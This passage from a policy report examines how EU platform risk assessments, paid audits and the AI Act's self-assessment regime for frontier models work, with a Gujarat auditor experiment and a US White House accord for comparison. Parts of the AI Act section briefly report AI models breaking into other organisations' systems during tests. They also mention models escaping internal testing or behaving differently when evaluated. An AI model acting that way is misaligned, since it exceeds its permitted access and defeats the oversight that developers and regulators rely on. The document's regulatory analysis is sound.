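The clearest product change under these rules was TikTok's withdrawal of a reward programme from the EU. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a lighter version of its app, in France and Spain. The programme gave the app's users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for gift vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, in particular that it might be addictive for children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August the Commission accepted its binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

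This was safety work, since it removed a feature that TikTok had wanted to keep, but it came from the Commission's investigation rather than a self-assessment. Still, the duty to assess helped the Commission act fast. The Commission could object that TikTok had skipped a required step, and did not first have to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted.

A bad risk assessment is much harder to challenge than a missing one. In February 2024 the European Commission began investigating, among other things, whether TikTok's main feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of ever more similar videos. It reached a preliminary finding only on 6 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* faults both the company's risk assessment and its safeguards, citing repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin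 (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly. TikTok can still contest the finding, which does not oblige the company to change the feed in the meantime.

TikTok also warned in its first report that election misinformation could erode trust in a vote. The digital rights group EFF notes that the report devoted eight pages to elections and civic debate. In late 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the results of a presidential election after allegations of influence operations on TikTok, and the Commission opened an investigation into how the company had managed the risk. The investigation doesn't establish that TikTok was at fault, but naming a risk in a report doesn't guarantee that a company is ready for it.

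AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, may have to make more concrete changes. The Commission found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that sellers could avoid checks by listing goods in the wrong category. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the company had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan to correct how it assesses and mitigates risks. Here too, the pressure came from a Commission decision, which carried a fine, after the company's own yearly assessments had failed to fix the problem.

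Changes that a company made because of its own assessment are harder to find. Google's first report listed "new or enhanced" measures, but many were promises to keep "continuously improving" something. Meta reported that it now gave less weight to comments and shares when recommending some posts, and TikTok reported that it had run a simulation of a live-streamed mass shooting. Both are real work, but neither company showed that its assessment had prompted it. Bernard had the same difficulty with all of the reports. Some effects may be invisible from outside, because a public report would not show that a company's lawyers had stopped a feature before launch. But TikTok launched its reward programme without the assessment that might have stopped it, even though the company was already under investigation, which is a reason not to assume that there are many such cases.

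### Chatbots and built-in AI

The Act doesn't mention AI chatbots, but on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

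ChatGPT's designation leaves open how much of the service OpenAI has to assess. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience, and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If OpenAI accepted that view, it would have to consider how conversations affect minors, mental health and public security. On a narrower view, it could concentrate on how ChatGPT selects and cites websites, including whether it draws readers away from news publishers. OpenAI writes the assessment, so it will choose the scope first, though the Commission can challenge that choice. The designation also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, so outsiders will not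 have to rely only on OpenAI's own account.

Platforms that already fall under the Act have had to consider the AI built into their services. Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, whereas the 2026 reports discuss it across many kinds of harm. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide or self-harm and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed, this figure doesn't show how well the labelling works.

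X's treatment of Grok, the chatbot built into its service, is the most revealing. Following the spread of manipulated sexual images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material, the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed Grok's risks. It is also investigating whether X submitted a special assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But it mostly treats the problem as one of images made elsewhere and then posted on X, much as Meta's first report attributed the danger to its users' behaviour. An AI developer that assesses its own product can likewise describe almost any harm as misuse by somebody else.

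## Audits that the platform pays for

The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to have an outside auditor check, at least once a year, whether it complies with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The platform chooses and pays the auditor.

### How the audits work

Article 37 of the Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets rules to keep the auditor independent and competent. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skill. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. Under these rules, a platform can't pay extra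 for a good opinion, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform itself checks whether a candidate auditor is independent, and the two sign a contract that becomes an annex to the audit report. The platform must then give the auditor all the data it needs, including personal data, and access to its staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. It must not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions.

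The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on sufficient evidence. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor only has to state that it found no evidence of a material error. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that there are few precedents for applying reasonable assurance to anything as hard to quantify as a platform's internal systems.

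For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but the auditor suggests improvements. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can fail for sending late notifications as well as for ignoring a serious risk. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

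If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" describing what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative measures it has taken. The auditor's opinion doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The Commission can use the audit in its supervision, but it must make its own finding before it can fine the platform.

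### What the auditors found

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The platforms published these audit reports in late 2024 and a second round a year later.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

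The results look better when counted by duty. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the rounds, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Results for some duties improved much more than for others, and for one duty they got much worse.

| Duty | Negative conclusions, first round | Negative conclusions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
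| Process those reports promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
| Explain to users why their content was restricted | 26% | 5% |
| Publish complete reports on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations that don't use profiling | 22% | 0% |

Auditors rarely failed a platform on systemic risk. In the second round, 5 per cent of their conclusions on identifying risks and 9 per cent of those on reducing them were negative. "Positive with comments" was far more common, at 45 and 43 per cent. In the first round, X was the only service to receive a negative conclusion on either duty.

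The first-round totals are uncertain. Zornetta's table lists no negative conclusions for eleven of the 19 services, whereas KPMG found that Wikipedia was the only platform without any. The auditors used different formats, which probably makes their conclusions hard to count, let alone compare.

Individual findings are often more informative than the totals. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. YouTube missed its own four-day target for sending moderation decisions to the EU's public database in 14 per cent of cases. LinkedIn's auditor could not verify the company's transparency figures because LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced them.

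### Why so few platforms fail on risk

The platform supplies much of the standard that the auditor judges it by. The delegated regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is poor, the regulation's preamble recommends a conclusion of "positive with comments", so a platform with a weak benchmark can still pass.

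Holznagel disagrees with this reading in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, arguing that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act, so they have to decide for themselves what the Act demands. EY did not do this when it audited Facebook. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. It copied the text of the Act into its report as the audit criteria and added Meta's definitions where Meta had defined a term.

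One such definition concerns the Act's ban on profiling-based advertising to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta defined reasonable certainty by the user's stated age, and EY accepted this. A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 therefore counts as an adult, even if their behaviour on the service makes it obvious that they are a child.

Auditors also did little testing of how the platforms' algorithms behave. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked three rules in four first-round reports.

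| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
| No profiling-based advertising to minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or error rate | Accepted the user's stated age; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
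| No targeting based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

None of the checks on sensitive data could detect an algorithm that inferred someone's illness from harmless information and used that inference to choose advertisements. Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok, whose auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, looked worse than platforms whose auditors made confident claims with little support. Auditors who are penalised for admitting such limits will learn to write more vaguely, though four reports are too few to establish a general pattern.

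In its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. The delegated regulation requires tests only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after reviewing the platform's controls and data. It is hard to see how an auditor could have no such doubts, given how much researchers and journalists have written about recommendation algorithms.

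The third reason is that auditors often decline to judge a duty that the Commission is investigating. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases, because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

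Nothing in Article 37 expressly allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is looking at it. An auditor who lacks enough evidence should say so, but Article 37 gives auditors access to all the relevant data, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Any audit might miss some evidence. Skipping these duties also removes audit scrutiny from the platforms and duties that worry the Commission most.

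### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risk. FTI still reached negative conclusions on those duties. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but didn't produce it. FTI also objected that X treated its policy of limiting the reach of some posts purely as a safeguard. Because that policy leaves borderline posts online, FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy added to the risk.

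FTI was less thorough on other points. It found that X had complied fully with its duty to send moderation decisions to the EU's database. But according to Zornetta, X reported no use of automation in the database, while its transparency report included 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service. FTI also approved X's arrangements for giving researchers access to public data, which the Commission had alleged were unlawful.

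X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group.

BDO's audit of X, published in November 2025, gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. KPMG reports that BDO's other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram had dealt with the same problem by giving no overall opinion. On systemic risk, readers of BDO's audit therefore learned only that the Commission was investigating X, which was already public on the Commission's website.

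X may not have switched auditors to find a more lenient one. Some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically, and AliExpress also changed its auditor between the rounds. But X could have predicted from the industry group's advice that BDO would stay silent where FTI had been critical. FTI showed its independence by criticising X, but it could act as an independent check only while it had the contract. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't address this problem, because an auditor can lose far more from a cancelled contract than from a reduced fee.

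Booking.com kept Deloitte as its auditor even though, by Zornetta's count, Deloitte reached 17 negative conclusions about the platform in the first round and could not decide on another 30 points. Payment by the platform is therefore not enough to explain the weak audits. A controlled experiment can separate the effect of payment from other causes better than a comparison of individual cases can.

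### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new arrangement for two years and left the others under the old one.

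In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditor's measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke. When the engineers took their own measurements, 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which careless measurement would not explain, so the auditors had apparently been writing down numbers that let their clients pass.

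The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, since Gujarat's regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

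This is strong evidence that auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays can mislead regulators on a large scale, and that a better system can make companies do real safety work. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone, because the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid the fee and the chance of being caught at the same time, and later added the bonus for accuracy. A law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

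### Can the same reform work for algorithms?

The engineers in Gujarat could catch a false reading because a chimney emits a measurable amount of dust and the law sets a limit for it. A recommendation algorithm has no comparable number. It shows each user something different and changes constantly, so a different result from a second auditor a month later does not prove the first was wrong. Auditors cannot rely on the platform's own explanations instead. Solarova and colleagues cite research that used accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34 per cent of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok said it had recommended the video because the user had commented on similar ones.

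The lack of a legal limit matters even more, because a platform's auditor can accept the platform's benchmark and truthfully report that the platform met it. An auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number to please a factory. Random assignment would give the platform's auditor less reason to be lenient, but it would not provide a better benchmark. Paying a bonus for accuracy would also require knowing the right answer.

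The reform should carry over better to measurable duties. Holznagel notes that under an earlier German law on online hate speech, testers sent platforms many reports of illegal content and watched how they responded. An official could repeat such a test to check an auditor's figures. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose randomly sampling posts both before and after a platform has moderated them. These samples would give an estimate of how much illegal content gets through, although lawyers would still disagree about whether some posts are illegal.

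Solarova and colleagues suggest using simulated users to audit algorithms. In their example, automated accounts pose as teenagers aged 14 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. They use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor compares how many advertisements match their interests. If the teenagers don't see significantly fewer matching advertisements, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors. But a small test can easily miss a real difference, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The researchers acknowledge other problems, including that simulated users behave unnaturally and that such audits are hard to replicate. Even so, unlike reading the documentation, this method would measure what the algorithm does.

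Assigning auditors at random would also be harder than in Gujarat. Three firms did nearly all of the first audits, and few others meet the Act's requirements for both expertise and independence. The Commission could instead appoint each platform's auditor for a fixed term of several years and collect the fee from the platform. The platform could then not drop an auditor for criticizing it, and the Commission could require the same tests on every platform and repeat a sample of them. A public official would still have to decide how much risk auditors should treat as too much.

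### What the audits have achieved

Even cautious auditors have made platforms reveal things they had not published. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook interprets its duty to decide complaints "without undue delay" as a 72-hour limit. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook first acts after seven violations in a year, by blocking the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Now that this rule is public, regulators and campaigners can argue that it is too lenient.

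The large number of negative overall opinions is also evidence that auditors don't simply tell their clients what they want to hear. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of any platform in the second. KPMG's method somewhat exaggerates that change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act and KPMG counted it once for every duty in the article.

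Platforms also showed signs of learning between the rounds. KPMG found that most had set up a general process for managing risks by the second round, and that auditors no longer failed any platform on recommendation algorithms. But part of the overall improvement has other causes. The second round covered four services that the first did not, and X's negative conclusions disappeared when it changed auditors.

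Many of the auditors' recommendations are about paperwork. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of these auditors said that a particular feature should have had one. A year later, auditors were still asking platforms to better document how they assessed new features.

The improvements that users would notice mostly involve duties that specify what a platform must do. More platforms now explain why they removed a post and offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. According to its first audit, Booking.com had not always told users why it rejected their content, and it phased in its system for reporting those decisions to the Commission between August 2023 and April 2024. An auditor could find these failures by checking whether the company had sent the notices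 and reports, without judging how dangerous the service was.

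## Model developers' self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable models assess the dangers themselves, decide whether those dangers are acceptable and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act does not require companies that develop AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, though the EU requires this of very large online platforms.

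### Which models the duties cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which in this Act means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have extra duties.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model can also qualify because of its effect on the EU market, according to the European Commission. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

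The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

### From framework to model report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk.

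A provider that signs the code starts by writing a safety framework. The framework must define tiers of risk, justify the criteria for calling a risk acceptable, and describe the safeguards the provider would need at each tier. It must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Unlike SB 53, the code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office can object that a framework is too weak.

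The provider then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes these as non-negotiable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same four categories. The provider must also work out for itself whether its model poses any other risks.

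Testing begins during development. The provider sets "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users, and runs quick, often automated tests whenever the model reaches one. Before release, the provider must carry out a full assessment, analysing each risk and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.

The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. Suppose it finds in testing that a new model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended companies, and its framework requires strict access controls for such a model. The provider adds the controls, assesses the risk again and repeats the process until it judges the risk acceptable. No official sets the acceptable level of risk or approves the decision.

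According to the law firm BCLP, the provider must send the AI Office a model report before placing the model on the market. The report must cover the risks the provider identified, its analysis and its safeguards. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's description of these summaries as "high-level descriptions".

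The deadlines leave the AI Office little time to intervene before a release. Suppose a developer notifies the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. It must confirm its framework by 18 March, two weeks before the release. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Officials may have about a week to read the framework before the release, and even less to read the model report.

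Full access to these documents is still a major advantage over California's system. The Midas Project had to search OpenAI's public documents for Astra's missing tier on loss of control, while the AI Office can demand the company's analysis. The code also requires providers to record how and why they changed their frameworks. Zhu found that companies' accounts obscure many such changes, but officials who have both full versions don't have to rely on those accounts.

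### When a provider needs outside evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent outside evaluators test their models. The outside evaluators need relevant expertise, and the provider must give them adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), this access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because tests of the finished product may measure only how well its filters work, rather than what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

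The code lets a provider skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that similarity depends partly on the two models' benchmark scores. Exempting similar models makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would waste the time of scarce experts. But models with similar scores can pose different risks if one has more powerful tools or weaker safeguards, and the provider itself makes the comparison.

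The second exception may matter more while qualified evaluators are so scarce. The code also doesn't specify how much access evaluators need, and developers have typically given outside evaluators limited access, information and time.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission's list, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign.

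Refusing to sign the code of practice does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI would with an equally capable model, but it must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The main legal benefit of signing is therefore an agreed method of proving compliance, and signatories can still be investigated.

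There is little evidence so far that signing makes companies more open. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from four signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories' models scored an average of 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. They did better on information about use and deployment (63.0 per cent against 46.8) but worse on training and data (45.1 against 51.2) and on computing and energy (5.6 against 16.7).

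This comparison is a weak test of the code's safety chapter because it concerns general transparency. The other developers also released more open-weight models, which require more documentation, and the comparison can't show what the signatories would have disclosed without the code. The model reports would be better evidence, but they go to the AI Office, and outside researchers can study only the summaries.

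### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have a transition period. The AI Office could only ask for cooperation during the first year, but has been able to compel it since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do through the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance |
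| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough, or when its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk. Before testing a model or ordering measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The Commission closed a case in a similar way under the Digital Services Act when it made TikTok's promise to withdraw its reward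 programme binding.

Before August, officials could examine a model only if its developer agreed. Under that arrangement, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, IAPP reported. Officials can now demand access. A company that refuses a request for information or blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

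### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of the questions. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had not received the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with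 them.

Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia how they comply with the copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, and whether new models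 were becoming harder to monitor.

The public knows almost nothing about how OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that both companies had replied and that officials were assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

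Any investigation will have to deal with a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in internal testing. Its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that a model that escapes during internal testing may therefore fall outside the Act's duties altogether. But Stanciuc's article cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

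The code supports the Commission's reading, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act will have the same gap as China's generative AI measures, which exempt models that a company uses only internally. The AI Office could then examine what a developer says about a model on the market, but might have no power over a more dangerous one that the developer hasn't released.

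### Can the AI Office recognise a hollow assessment?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 15 providers have the extra duties, that is fewer than three people for each. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by using headhunters and offering much higher pay than government usually does. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office as enforcement began.

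Even a small team can find missing documents. In January 2026, leading commercial developers had provided only broad descriptions of their training data, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. By August the AI Office knew which companies had published nothing and was writing to them. A small team can also catch contradictions, such as when a provider reports a dangerous capability but omits the safeguard its framework requires.

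Comparison is probably the AI Office's best tool, because the Office can obtain full frameworks and model reports that competing companies don't show each other. If four developers test a model's hacking ability in a simulated network and a fifth relies on multiple-choice questions, officials can ask the fifth why. They can see that one company's test is much weaker without knowing what the perfect test would be. This works less well if all the companies make the same mistake, or if they define their tiers too differently for the results to be compared.

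A polished report based on weak tests is much harder to detect. Developers can underestimate a model's capabilities because they gave it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions, and the report may not reveal this. To find out, the AI Office would have to run its own tests. It has the legal power to do so and can bring in experts, but few people are qualified and the companies want to hire them too. Signatories of the November open letter described by Uuk, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about evaluation results and the amount of computing used, which helps determine whether a model's provider has the extra duties.

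Even a well-staffed regulator would miss some errors, because a model that behaves differently during testing can look safe to both the AI Office and its developer. Company insiders may notice warning signs that don't appear in any report. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for these insiders, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

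Even if officials find a weak assessment, they still have to show that it breaks the law, and Article 55 contains no numerical limit. The Commission's experience with TikTok suggests that this may be slow. It acted within weeks when TikTok had skipped an assessment, but took almost two years to reach even a preliminary view that the company had inadequately assessed the risks of addictive design. For now, the AI Office can probably deter developers from submitting no assessment or a careless one, but it has not yet shown that it can catch a developer whose well-written assessment is based on poor testing.

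### Complaints of burden and of deference

Developers objected to the code before it took effect. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed it but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation.

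The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is weaker for safety than it may be for copyright. Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks, and the code lets them choose most of the methods. A company that dislikes the code's approach can refuse to sign and propose its own methods. The worry about cost is more convincing for smaller developers whose models pass the computing threshold but are not among the most capable. The code lets them comply in simpler ways, but they still have to assess risks that may arise only in more advanced models.

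Other critics think the code leaves too much to the companies. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), written while the code was still a draft, argued that the Act had already settled which risks providers must assess, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code names only four risks that every signatory must assess. The Commission's announcement of enforcement in August 2026 lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, but a signatory can conclude from its own analysis that its model doesn't pose such a threat.

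The critics are right that this gives companies room to leave out inconvenient risks, as Meta did when it based its platform assessments on its own content rules. But a longer compulsory list could make matters worse. The first platform assessments covered dozens of risks but included little about whether the measures against them worked. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office would learn more from a few risks it could test than from reading about many.

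Raising the computing threshold would partly answer both complaints, because fewer companies would have to write reports and officials could examine each report more closely. But a model trained with less computation could be as capable as the largest ones, so the Commission would need to keep watching models below the threshold and use its power to classify them as systemic risks when their abilities justify it.

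## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers for frontier AI

The EU excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. American federal law doesn't require an evaluation, so the White House has asked companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed an accord under which each company would hire an outside auditor to check its safety controls.

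### The White House accord

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The document has two names: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

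1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
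4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second layer resembles Braithwaite's internal inspection group, but Braithwaite wanted the compliance director to tell a regulator whenever management overruled the group. Under the accord, unfavorable findings go no further than the company's own board.

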